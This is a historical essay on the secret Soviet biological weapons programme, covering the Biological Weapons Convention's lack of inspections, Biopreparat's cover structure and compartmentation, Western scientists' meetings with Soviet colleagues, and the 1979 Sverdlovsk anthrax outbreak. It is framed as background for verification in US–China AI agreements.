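# The secret Soviet biological weapons programme, its scientists' meetings with the West, and what it implies for trust and verification in AI talks

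## The treaty, the scientists' meetings and the problem of checking

The Soviet biological weapons programme was a secret state effort to make weapons from disease-causing microbes and toxins. It began in 1928, and the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty banning such weapons, which its own diplomats had helped to write. It nevertheless continued the programme for about two decades. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities, spread over three ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By his account, the US and British governments held that the work was still going on in September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. While the programme was running, Soviet scientists also met Western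 colleagues to discuss how to prevent biological warfare. American and Soviet working groups were still meeting in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons in October 1989, according to the minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1989).

People who debate whether the United States and China could make agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) and rely on them now cite the Soviet case. Its lessons depend on what the treaty required of its members and why outsiders found it so hard to tell who was complying.

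### What the treaty forbids and what it allows

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons but let states own them. The BWC banned possession as well. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty entered into force on 26 March 1975, now has 189 member states, and was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

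Under Article I, the treaty's central provision, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means disease-preventing). The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

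The ban is not absolute, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. A laboratory may keep a lethal bacterium to make a vaccine against it, and an army may keep some to test its masks and detectors. The treaty contains no list of forbidden organisms. A list would go out of date as biology advances, whereas a ban on hostile purposes also covers organisms that nobody has made yet. The drawback is that the same flask of bacteria can be legal or illegal, depending on what its owner means to do with it.

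The rule on equipment has the same problem. The United States once argued, in reply to another state's reservation, that the rule covers only items whose design shows that they could have no use other than the forbidden one, or that their makers intended them for it. The ICRC remarks that few items would meet these criteria. The treaty also does not ban research. Britain's original draft did, but Leitenberg notes that the United States and the Soviet Union removed the ban when they settled the final wording between them.

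Most of the other articles follow from the first. Members must destroy any weapons they hold or divert them to peaceful purposes (Article II), must not help anyone else to acquire them (Article III) and must enforce the ban on their own territory (Article IV). Article X, however, commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment, materials and information for peaceful ends, so the treaty encourages trade in things a weapons maker would also want.

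### A treaty without inspectors

A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that state under Article V, either directly or together with the other members. It can also ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI, and all members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

The weak point was that the Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Security Council, could veto any investigation, including one of itself. It had already used its veto to block such an investigation. *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (Perry Robinson, 1998) describes how China and North Korea accused the UN forces of germ warfare during the Korean War, and the United States proposed that the Red Cross investigate. The Soviet Union vetoed the proposal, although the accusers were its own allies.

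Beyond these two articles, the treaty has almost no means of checking compliance. It provides no inspectors, no agency and no procedure for visiting a suspect site. Britain's draft had included on-site checks, but the final treaty left these out, along with the ban on research. Britain had little faith in checking anyway, and its ambassador told the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1968 that a fully effective system was "beyond the wit of man". James Revill of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research quotes this remark in his chapter of Lele's *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). Negotiators also feared that inspections would have to be extremely intrusive to be useful, and that inspectors would take secrets from drug companies and defensive military laboratories.

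Perry Robinson, a British specialist who took part in unofficial talks on these weapons for some thirty years, judged that the two superpowers accepted such a bare treaty for quite different reasons. The American reason is fairly clear. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in November 1969 and, in Revill's account, doubted they were much use to a powerful state, so an unenforced ban seemed to carry little risk. The Soviet leadership was about to break the treaty, and inspectors would have been in the way.

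The gap remains. Treaty members run a four-person support unit on about $2.1 million a year. By comparison, Revill reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out 2,975 verification missions in 2022 and that, before the COVID-19 pandemic, the body overseeing the ban on chemical weapons made 241 inspections of industrial plants a year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that members were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August 2026, with one short session left before their working group had to report.

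### Why purpose is hard to see

Vaccine plants and weapons plants can both have freezers full of dangerous bacteria, staff in protective suits and a hall of fermenters, the steel tanks in which microbes multiply in a nutrient liquid. A foreign visitor who sees these things might be in either kind of plant, or in a vaccine plant whose managers have orders to switch to making weapons in wartime. Specialists call such knowledge, equipment and sites dual use because they can serve both peaceful and military ends. Joshua Lederberg, the American geneticist who led his academy's talks with Soviet scientists on biological weapons, said at a meeting in April 1986 that much of the research that went into controlling a disease could also serve to make variants of it, according to the minutes (National Academy of Sciences, 1986).

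Limits on quantity help less than one might expect, because microbes, unlike plutonium, can be grown from a tiny sample. According to a government paper that Revill quotes, a stock below any agreed limit could exceed it "within a matter of hours". A state with a small lawful collection of microbes and idle fermentation tanks therefore needs no illegal stockpile in peacetime. Chemical weapons are easier to check in this respect, since inspectors can identify and list the factories that make their ingredients.

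The experts had expected all this. In 1959 a Pugwash conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War concluded that inspection for chemical and biological weapons would be "incomparably more difficult" than for atomic ones. At a later meeting reported by Pugwash (2025), a British speaker's list of unsolved problems still began with the boundary between defensive and offensive work.

Some specialists now think that real verification of the BWC may be impossible. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, traces that view to dual use, because an observer cannot "immediately distinguish" legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme. Strong suspicion can still build over months or years, for example if a plant has enormous fermenters but no product to sell, or if an institute full of good microbiologists publishes nothing.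 But each of these oddities has possible innocent explanations. Companies guard their processes and armies guard the weak points in their defences, so secrecy alone proves very little.

### Four ways of learning about a rival

When the other side may be lying, verification means finding out whether it is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. Diplomats often use the term more loosely. A recent Swiss paper, which Revill also quotes, defines it as collecting and assessing data to reach an informed judgement of compliance, and that would include much material that the suspected state itself supplied. Governments learn about each other's weapons from declarations, inspection, intelligence and conversation, and these sources differ greatly in how much they depend on that state's honesty.

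A declaration is a state's own report of its sites and activities. The BWC as signed did not call for regular declarations, but its members later agreed to exchange them as a confidence-building measure, a politically agreed step meant to reduce suspicion. A state that is cheating can leave its secret site out. A false declaration still has some value to the other side, because it puts a definite claim on record, and anyone who later learns the truth can compare it with that claim.

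Inspection lets outsiders enter a building, take samples, read logbooks and question staff, so it depends much less on the host's word. But the host usually knows when the inspectors are coming and can clean, move or rename things before they arrive. Inspectors also need to know where to go, and if they work only from the host's declarations, they will visit only the sites the host has chosen to list.

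A state can gather intelligence on another without its permission. Some of this intelligence comes from satellites, intercepted signals and other ways of watching from a distance, which arms controllers call national technical means. These worked well for counting missile silos, which are large and sit in the open. They work much less well for biology, since a photograph of a roof cannot show whether the tanks beneath it hold vaccine. Only a few states can afford them, and a state that has them may lose interest in shared verification. DB Venkatesh Varma, an Indian diplomat who negotiated on the BWC in the late 1990s, writes in Lele's volume that the United States found treaty inspections less attractive once it had its own technical means.

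The other part of intelligence comes from insiders, people with direct knowledge of a secret programme who defect or report from within. An insider can explain what the work is for, which a satellite cannot show and an inspector often cannot establish. But governments cannot control when someone will defect. Insiders know only their own part of the programme, they may exaggerate to please their hosts, and a government that wants to protect them may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else.

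### Talking to the other side's scientists

Conversation is the hardest of the four to judge, because its organisers mostly have aims other than catching cheats. Diplomats call official negotiation Track I. Track II is unofficial dialogue between experts from two countries, often with their governments' knowledge. The term first appeared in print in 1981, in an article co-written by the American diplomat Joseph Montville. *Track Two Diplomacy* (Montville, 2006) quotes his original definition, which describes such contact as "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis", whereas a verifier has to start from the worst case. Montville insisted in 1987 that Track II was no substitute for dealings between governments. He saw it as a way to explore solutions out of public view, without the pressure to bargain.

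Pugwash is the oldest forum of this kind for biological weapons. It is named after the Nova Scotia fishing village where 22 scientists from ten countries, three of them from the Soviet Union, met in July 1957 to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Participants come as private individuals, though many advise their governments. The organisation turned to chemical and biological weapons in 1959 and set up a study group on biological warfare in 1964. Its own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2003), credits it with a useful background role in preparing several treaties, including the BWC. That is hard to confirm because Pugwash forbids participants to disclose who said what, so that people can speak freely. Perry Robinson admitted that this rule left even a sympathetic historian with little more than speculation about what the talks had achieved.

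Two details in his history show how much the quality of such talk could vary. At the 1959 conference Mikhail Dubinin, a Soviet chemist with long ties to his country's chemical warfare work, estimated the lethal dose of a family of nerve agents whose identity was still secret in the West. His estimate was accurate, important and sensitive, and the US Army did not publish its own figures for about another twenty years. But Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, also attended, as he did each of the first fifteen Pugwash conferences. The other participants generally took him for an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service.

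In 1959 the Soviet and American academies of sciences agreed on exchange visits by leading scientists, as described in the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences created the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) to talk to its Soviet counterpart about weapons at a time when the two governments were not doing so. The meetings began in 1981, and CISAC opened a similar dialogue with China in 1988. According to the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues*, the meetings rested on the idea that scientific facts are free of ideology and that scientists respect one another's achievements whatever their politics. Such meetings work well when the dispute is about a fact that both sides can calculate, such as the range of a missile, but a visiting scientist cannot calculate the purpose of a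 locked laboratory and has to be told it by someone who knows and is free to say.

From the mid-1980s, a CISAC group held separate talks on biological weapons with the Soviet academy. After a meeting in Moscow in October 1986, Lederberg (1986) noted that all but one of the Soviet scientists present had very little background in the subject, and that they had been briefed on it about a week before the Americans arrived.

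## How the Soviet programme was set up and hidden, 1971 to 1989

When President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, the Soviet programme was close to failure. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked for Biopreparat, recalled that it had achieved so little in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) offers two explanations. Most senior officers had come to see nuclear weapons as far superior to any other weapon. Soviet biology had also not recovered from the influence of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics. The suppression ended after 1964, but in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

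In 1969 the CIA reported that Soviet officers were sceptical of biological weapons, because the effects were slow and unpredictable and their own population was vulnerable. Nixon's advisers drew on that analysis. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, calls it far off the mark, which is true of the next twenty years, because the CIA did not foresee that the Soviet leadership would change its mind within about two years. As a description of 1969, though, the analysis fits Domaradskij's recollection fairly well.

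### The founding decrees

In 1971 Soviet diplomats dropped their opposition to Britain's proposal for a separate treaty on biological weapons and agreed with the Americans on a version without inspections. But at the very end of that year, according to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party under Leonid Brezhnev approved a large expansion of the weapons programme.

Other accounts give different dates. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. He reports a top secret edict of 1971 that gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, and a second edict in 1974 on biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. Smithson describes a secret decree in 1971, a secret supervising council in 1972 and another decree in 1973 that established Biopreparat. Zilinskas also quotes a recent director of one of the institutes involved, who spoke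 of decrees in 1973, 1981 and 1985.

Nobody outside Russia can settle this, because the Russian government still keeps the papers secret. But the accounts mostly agree that the leadership decided on the programme by the end of 1971 and then built the organisation over the next two or three years. So the Soviet Union had already decided on the programme when it signed the BWC, although it was not legally in breach until the treaty came into force three years later.

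The 1974 edict probably helped to hide the earlier one. Soviet biology was backward and the country needed better crops and drugs, so a foreigner who noticed new institutes and sudden funding had an official and partly true explanation. American analysts could see this half of the policy. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a public booklet from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, dated the Soviet drive for a biotechnology industry to 1974 and its renewal to 1981.

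### A scientist and a general

By most accounts, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist in his mid-thirties, revived the programme. He had joined the Communist Party at 28. In 1970 he became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and won the Lenin Prize. Soon afterwards he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and also advised the commission that oversaw the arms industry.

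Ovchinnikov had many contacts in the West, and Zilinskas thinks he probably learned from them how fast genetics was moving there. Scientists were just discovering how to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, which is now called genetic engineering. Soviet biologists could see that they were falling further behind. One of them, Aleksandr Baev, remembered how it affected him to hear that the US Congress had granted $10 million for genetics in the 1971 budget.

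In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that the country needed to use the new biology for weapons to defend itself. He is said to have modelled it on a 1938 memorandum in which a physicist urged Stalin to build nuclear weapons. The earlier proposal had called for a large programme in secret cities, and Ovchinnikov asked for a similar long commitment of state money. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected in 1989. He had never read the memorandum and knew of it from friends in the Academy.

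Ovchinnikov's reasons were probably not mainly military. People who knew the system say he remarked that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, but several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg, his co-author on a history of the programme, that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons. They thought he wanted political power and money to distribute among the scientists he favoured, which would mean that the largest biological weapons programme in history began partly as a way to fund Soviet molecular biology.

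Ovchinnikov, a chemist, could not order weapons himself. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to his defence minister, and the General Staff, the armed forces' planning body, decided what to buy. Its expert on biological weapons was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the work since the 1950s and now had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless. Ovchinnikov could explain to him why the next generation of weapons would be better than the last, and Smirnov could provide a military customer in return. The General Staff abolished Smirnov's old 7th Directorate and created a 15th Directorate for the new programme, which Smirnov headed until he retired in 1985.

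The General Staff's plans for using the weapons are much less clear. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a report on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, describes a plan to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with plagues that would kill the survivors. Many of the scientists they interviewed thought the target was China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their common border in 1969, and one senior Soviet general recalled three General Staff exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Yuri Kalinin, who directed Biopreparat, said that biological weapons gave a surprise advantage for a tiny fraction of what other weapons cost.

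None of the scientists had the clearance to know the war plans, so the hardware is better evidence than their guesses. Leitenberg found that the Soviet military had spray tanks and small bombs for medium-range aircraft, which could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. The programme would therefore have been of little use in the war the General Staff feared most, an all-out nuclear exchange with the United States. Military need alone is a poor explanation for the programme's size. Leitenberg and Zilinskas left the question open, according to the summary of their book in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

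### The belief that the Americans were cheating

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had attended KGB briefings where they were told that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some found these briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Others, especially in the army, may well have believed them.

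The Soviet side had some grounds for suspicion. Nixon's written order allowed research into the offensive aspects of disease agents where defence required it. In 1970 a US Army journal led with an article about "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only people of certain descent. Soviet military journals printed such articles only with official approval, and a Soviet officer could easily assume the same of the American one. In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, toured former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. He complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial.

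Soviet officials who believed the United States was cheating argued that the Pentagon had closed its own sites and moved the work to universities and drug companies. No visit could disprove this, because thousands of American biologists did work that might in principle serve a weapons programme. The United States faced the same difficulty with Soviet biology.

The people at the top probably did not believe that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. Zilinskas reasons that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence saw the raw reports and would have known that the Americans had stopped. Military intelligence also often exaggerated American strength to help generals get their budgets. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where biological weapons work was going on between 1971 and 1992.

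Some of the false evidence, however, came from the Americans. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After November 1969, without telling the rest of the government, they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The CIA and the National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) connects the deception with Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans.

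This operation could have been a cause, because the false reports arrived between late 1969 and mid-1971, when Ovchinnikov was making his case and the General Staff was deciding whether to accept it. Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, points to a further intensification of Soviet work in January 1973, but by Leitenberg's dates that came about eighteen months after the last false message, so the link is weak. Garthoff also traced a top secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that reviewed the evidence of a large and successful American programme and called for the Soviet Union to match it. The false messages about cheating cannot explain that decree, because the American programme was real in 1967.

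In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" and wrote that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Testifying to Congress in 2014, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and programme managers that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements can be true if the deception led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax work within a programme it would have had anyway.

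Leitenberg has little documentary evidence on this. His Central Committee papers never mention the American deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, when officials had little reason to revisit the intelligence reports of 1970. The interviews are stronger evidence, and they fit the rest of the record, in which Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology and Smirnov wanted to save his directorate. A story about American cheating made it harder for sceptical generals to refuse them, and the KGB could have told that story without a double agent.

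### How the organisation hid the work

After the Soviet Union signed the BWC, the programme needed stricter secrecy than nuclear weapons, which were legal. Officials needed a special permit, called F clearance, for access, and very few held one at the start. The secrecy worked well within the state. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners at length about the country's strategy and weapons, and according to Zilinskas, the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two resulting volumes.

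A council created in 1972 under the Academy of Sciences sat at the top of the hidden structure. It had a harmless title, the Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics, but Smithson describes its real task as advising on and supervising all the weapons work. In the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985; BCW stands for biological and chemical warfare), American intelligence agencies described such a council as a civilian body. According to the Soviet publications they had read, it dated from 1981, Ovchinnikov led it and it coordinated research at more than 200 institutions. There may have been two councils, or the same one may have acquired a public role. In either case, Ovchinnikov, who had argued for the weapons, was also openly in charge of much of the country's civilian biology.

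Biopreparat ran the industrial side of the programme. Officially it was a production association under the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, and in secret correspondence it was called P.O. Box A-1063. Many of its plants made real medicines and veterinary products and sold them at home and abroad, which made the cover story very hard to disprove. A foreign customer could buy a Biopreparat vaccine and find that it worked, and a visitor could watch the production line running.

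The army nevertheless controlled Biopreparat through the 15th Directorate, which paid for it, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. The directorate also ran about a dozen institutes of its own and a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Some of the military sites already had cover stories. In the late 1940s the defence ministry had turned an infantry school in Sverdlovsk into a biological weapons plant and announced it as an institute for research on military hygiene. An accident there in 1979 caused an anthrax outbreak, which the Soviet authorities blamed on bad meat.

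Other parts of the state each did a small share of the biological weapons work, all of which officials called "special problems". The agriculture ministry worked on diseases of crops and livestock, and the health ministry's research and anti-plague institutes looked for microbes that could be used in weapons. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences did research. The trade ministry bought equipment and laboratory animals without revealing what they were for. The KGB obtained dangerous strains, guarded the sites and spied on the people who worked in them. The justice ministry had special judges and lawyers for the programme, so disputes at secret institutes could be kept out of the ordinary courts.

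Part of the plan was to store as little as possible in peacetime. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight plants that the government kept ready for mobilisation. Together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war. In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss destroying the existing stocks while keeping the rest of the programme, although the destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. Early in 1987, by Smithson's account, Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan that included two new production facilities. Both steps are consistent with a move from stored weapons to standby capacity, which would have left inspectors less to find.

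### How large it was

Smithson, who has visited 16 of the sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, counts 40 to 50 facilities, as Leitenberg does, and estimates the staff at about 65,000. Roughly 30,000 worked in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 in agriculture. The remaining 10,000 or so worked for other bodies, and Smithson gives no separate figures for the health ministry or the Academy.

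The number of sites is harder to establish. Smithson's own list has nearly 40 in Biopreparat, about a dozen military institutes, six in agriculture, five in the Academy and about a dozen in health, more than 70 in total. The lower total presumably leaves out places where only a few laboratories did secret work. Most of the staff at such an institute were scientists doing ordinary research, so whether to count it as a site is partly a matter of judgement.

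Many of the figures also go back to one man, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who defected and later published a memoir. He had seen far more of the programme than most, but the CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he exaggerated how much agent it could produce. Alibek also described biological warheads for the SS-18, a missile that could have reached American cities. Smithson accepts his account, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that no such warhead was ever completed or tested. The staff and site numbers are therefore best taken as a rough guide to the programme's size, which was enormous even if they are too high by a third.

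### What each scientist could have told a foreigner

Many of the programme's scientists lived in remote, closed towns that did not appear on maps. They had good salaries, could use special shops and could take holidays in places closed to other citizens. Only a handful of the most trusted could go abroad. Censors, who had offices in the Academy of Sciences, the defence ministry and the KGB, checked everything before publication. Smithson reports that many scientists objected to the work on grounds of conscience but believed they could not resign without terrible consequences. They also had no free newspaper or independent member of parliament to tell about the programme.

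Managers within the institutes practised compartmentation, telling each worker only the part of the secret that the job required. Smithson describes four levels of access. Scientists at every level signed a promise of secrecy, so any frank talk with a foreigner carried a serious risk. If a scientist had taken that risk and answered a foreigner's questions truthfully, the value of the answers would have depended almost entirely on the scientist's level of access.

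Most recruits started at the first level. They came from the best universities to study, for instance, how a certain virus causes disease, and nobody told them that the work was connected to weapons. Such a scientist could have honestly told a visiting American that she did basic medical research. If pressed, she might have added that her managers forbade her to talk to the laboratory next door and that the building opposite had a surprising number of guards. Many recruits drew conclusions from such things. A foreigner who heard about them would have had reason for suspicion but no proof.

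At the second level, scientists learned that they were working for a secret military programme, and their superiors told them it was purely a defence against aggressive American plans. One man was so upset that he vomited within minutes of the briefing. A scientist who believed the programme was defensive could have sincerely assured a foreigner that the Soviet Union was keeping the treaty, which allows defensive research, and he would have passed even a perfect lie detector test. His false assurance would also have been more persuasive than an official denial, because he would have seemed to be confiding a military secret.

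Scientists did not learn that the purpose was to make weapons until the third level, where they also learned the outline of some of the projects. This was the lowest level at which a truthful answer would have revealed a violation. Those with fourth-level access knew the details of particular weapons and some of the connections between them, so they could also have named places and projects for a foreign government to check. Very few people knew about all the work even in their own institute, and only the most senior, such as Alibek, knew about the whole programme.

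A Western scientist could therefore learn little about the programme by judging whether Soviet colleagues were honest. Most Soviet biologists had no part in it and could deny it in good faith, as could everybody at the first two levels. Those who knew enough to lie were the ones the KGB had vetted most carefully before letting them travel. Meeting in a civilian building did not prove much either. According to the minutes of the National Academy of Sciences, the academies' working groups held their Moscow meeting of October 1989 at the Shemyakin Institute, which was Ovchinnikov's old institute. The director whom Zilinskas quotes named it among the institutes chosen to carry out the secret decrees, though he described the decrees' purpose as "biosecurity".

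Despite compartmentation, Biopreparat scientists learned a good deal about military plans from army colleagues, sometimes while relaxing together. By the early 1980s the rumour had spread through the Academy, and some of it had reached the West.

### What the West suspected

American intelligence on the programme was meagre and often of dubious value in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas in passages that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. They learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from files the American government has released.

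Even so, the main suspicion was in print by early 1984. Jack Anderson's Washington Post column *Soviets Plotting Biotech War, President Told* (1984) quoted secret CIA reports that the evidence pointed strongly to illegal production or storage of biological weapons. The CIA's sources ranged from low-level defectors to senior Soviet academicians. In one report, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have genetically engineered weapons ready in three to five years, but other scientists told Anderson this was more than a decade away. That December, in *Soviets Push Biological-Weapons Work* (1984), Anderson urged negotiators to raise the subject in any future disarmament talks.

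In April and May 1984 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an eight-part series by William Kucewicz, one of its editorial writers, that named Ovchinnikov as the head of the programme. According to ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare*, the series placed the work in three laboratories, in Moscow, Leningrad and near Novosibirsk in Siberia. Kucewicz started with accounts from Soviet émigrés, then looked for support in scientific journals. His instalment *Surveying the Lethal Literature* (1984) listed about three dozen Soviet papers on snake venoms, scorpion poisons and other toxins, nearly all of which had Ovchinnikov's name on them.

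Kucewicz had a precedent for this method. In 1976 the émigré geneticist Zhores Medvedev said that a huge nuclear accident had taken place in the Soviet Union in 1957. Western scientists doubted him until he found about a hundred Soviet papers that proved it. But so many papers on radioactive contamination are hard to explain without an accident, while biologists everywhere study toxins for good medical reasons. A Pentagon expert told Kucewicz that one could read the Soviet toxin papers as either weapons work or medical research.

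Elkan Blout, a Harvard biochemist and a foreign member of the Soviet Academy, made the same objection more forcefully in his reply to the newspaper. A recent review of the field had cited 180 papers from more than 60 laboratories in 12 countries. He pointed out that his own laboratory did similar work, so a Soviet journalist could have written the same article about him. Blout was right that the papers proved nothing, but he was wrong to take open publication as a clear sign that there was no secrecy. Soviet censors chose what the world would see, and a scientist with a secret programme could still publish the innocent part of his work. Blout may even have been right that the *published* research had no military aim.

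In June 1984, more than a thousand biochemists met in Moscow, with Ovchinnikov as host. *Word From Behind the Iron Curtain* (Kucewicz, 1985) reports that Soviet scientists there twice took a Western European colleague aside, in the open air or in noisy crowds where the KGB could not easily listen. They had heard on the radio about the American articles, and told him that the basic facts were correct, that Lev Sandakhchiev ran a biological warfare laboratory in Novosibirsk and that Ovchinnikov was in overall control. A recent defector separately told Kucewicz that people in the Academy knew of the programme quite well. The defector thought Ovchinnikov was seeking power but was also enthusiastic about a genetic weapon, which contradicts the impression of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas later interviewed.

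Much of this was right. Sandakhchiev did direct Vector, the programme's virus institute near Novosibirsk. So in at least one case, scientists talking privately revealed the truth five years before any senior insider defected, because a few of them chose to take a grave risk away from the official sessions. But those few had not worked on the project themselves and could give no precise details. Their Western colleague would not let the newspaper print even his nationality, for fear that the KGB would trace them. Readers therefore had to trust Kucewicz's report of what this man said others had told him.

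American government analysts reached a similar point in 1985. A CIA intelligence memorandum that year described secret laboratories across the country that kept small seed cultures, and civilian plants that could switch to making weapons within days or weeks. Leitenberg later described a similar system of mobilisation plants. Even the *Soviet Military Encyclopedia*, which Kucewicz quoted, had said that the microbiological industry could switch in this way and that this would complicate international monitoring. The American analysts' account was plausible, but they admitted that their data "do not incontrovertibly tie" the new agents to the tests they had observed, and they could not show the system operating at any site.

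In a booklet published a year later, the Defense Intelligence Agency accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, arguing that its effort was far larger than peaceful or protective work required. The agency conceded that peaceful and military research on disease were "virtually indistinguishable". The chapter on how the Soviet Union organised biological warfare covered the army's Chemical Troops but did not mention Biopreparat or the 15th Directorate. The agency had not identified the organisation chiefly responsible for the violation.

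American officials found it hard to persuade sceptics because they would not publish their best evidence. When the White House released a report on Soviet treaty violations in 1984, it removed the whole section on genetic engineering. The government also weakened its case by combining it with the accusation, made since the early 1980s, that the Soviet Union and its allies had sprayed toxins known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Many scientists had come to reject this accusation, but the CIA's memorandum treated it as established fact. In September 1988, while Biopreparat was working on the five-year plan that Gorbachev had approved, *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties*, in the FAS Public Interest Report, described the American evidence of Soviet violations as "largely discredited".

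In March 1993, after the Russian government admitted the programme, Kucewicz wrote to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that the news vindicated his series, and regretted that so many people had doubted it. He had been right about the programme and the man behind it. But the scientists who confirmed the story in Moscow knew of the work only by reputation, and the defector had learned of it from Ovchinnikov's colleagues. Nobody who had directed part of the programme was able to tell a Western government about it until 1989.

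## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and its false explanation, 1979 to 1994

The 1979 accident at the military biological site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, ten years before the first senior insider defected. American intelligence agencies blamed the site within a year. In 1986 the Soviet government let doctors who had treated the victims tell American scientists that bad meat had caused the deaths, and the scientists found them believable. One of those scientists later did more than anyone else to prove that the explanation was false.

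### The outbreak

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, had 1.2 million people in 1979 and was closed to most foreigners. Compound 19, the military's microbiology institute, stood on the city's southern side. From 4 April, people arrived at local hospitals with high fevers, and many died within days. One doctor remembered "mainly men dying, not many women, and not a single child", according to an extract from David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* on AbeBooks.

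The disease was anthrax, which mostly affects sheep, cattle and other grazing animals. The bacterium forms tough spores that can infect people through the skin, when they eat infected meat or, very rarely, when they breathe the spores in. Each route tends to produce its own form of the disease, so for years the argument about Sverdlovsk was largely about whether the victims had intestinal or inhalation anthrax.

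Vladimir Nikiforov, a leading Moscow specialist in infectious diseases, flew in on 6 April and suspected anthrax the next day, and laboratory tests soon confirmed it. Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister, took charge of the response. Officials put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned any they found at road checkpoints. But fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings in the worst-hit district, which made little sense if meat was the source. Clinics there vaccinated about four-fifths of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. The KGB later confiscated the hospital records.

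### The American accusation

A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident in October 1979. Early in 1980 it added that an explosion at a secret installation near Sverdlovsk had released anthrax and killed about a thousand people. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), American analysts then re-examined their satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

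In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that the disease was "probably pulmonary anthrax" and that an accident at the military site had caused it. Based on the number of victims, the committee argued that the site had held more of the agent than any peaceful purpose required. It also thought it highly probable that weapons work there was continuing. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but thought the evidence of current production was inadequate. The Soviet news agency TASS replied with an article titled "A Germ of Lying", and Soviet journals claimed that an outbreak among livestock had spread to people through meat.

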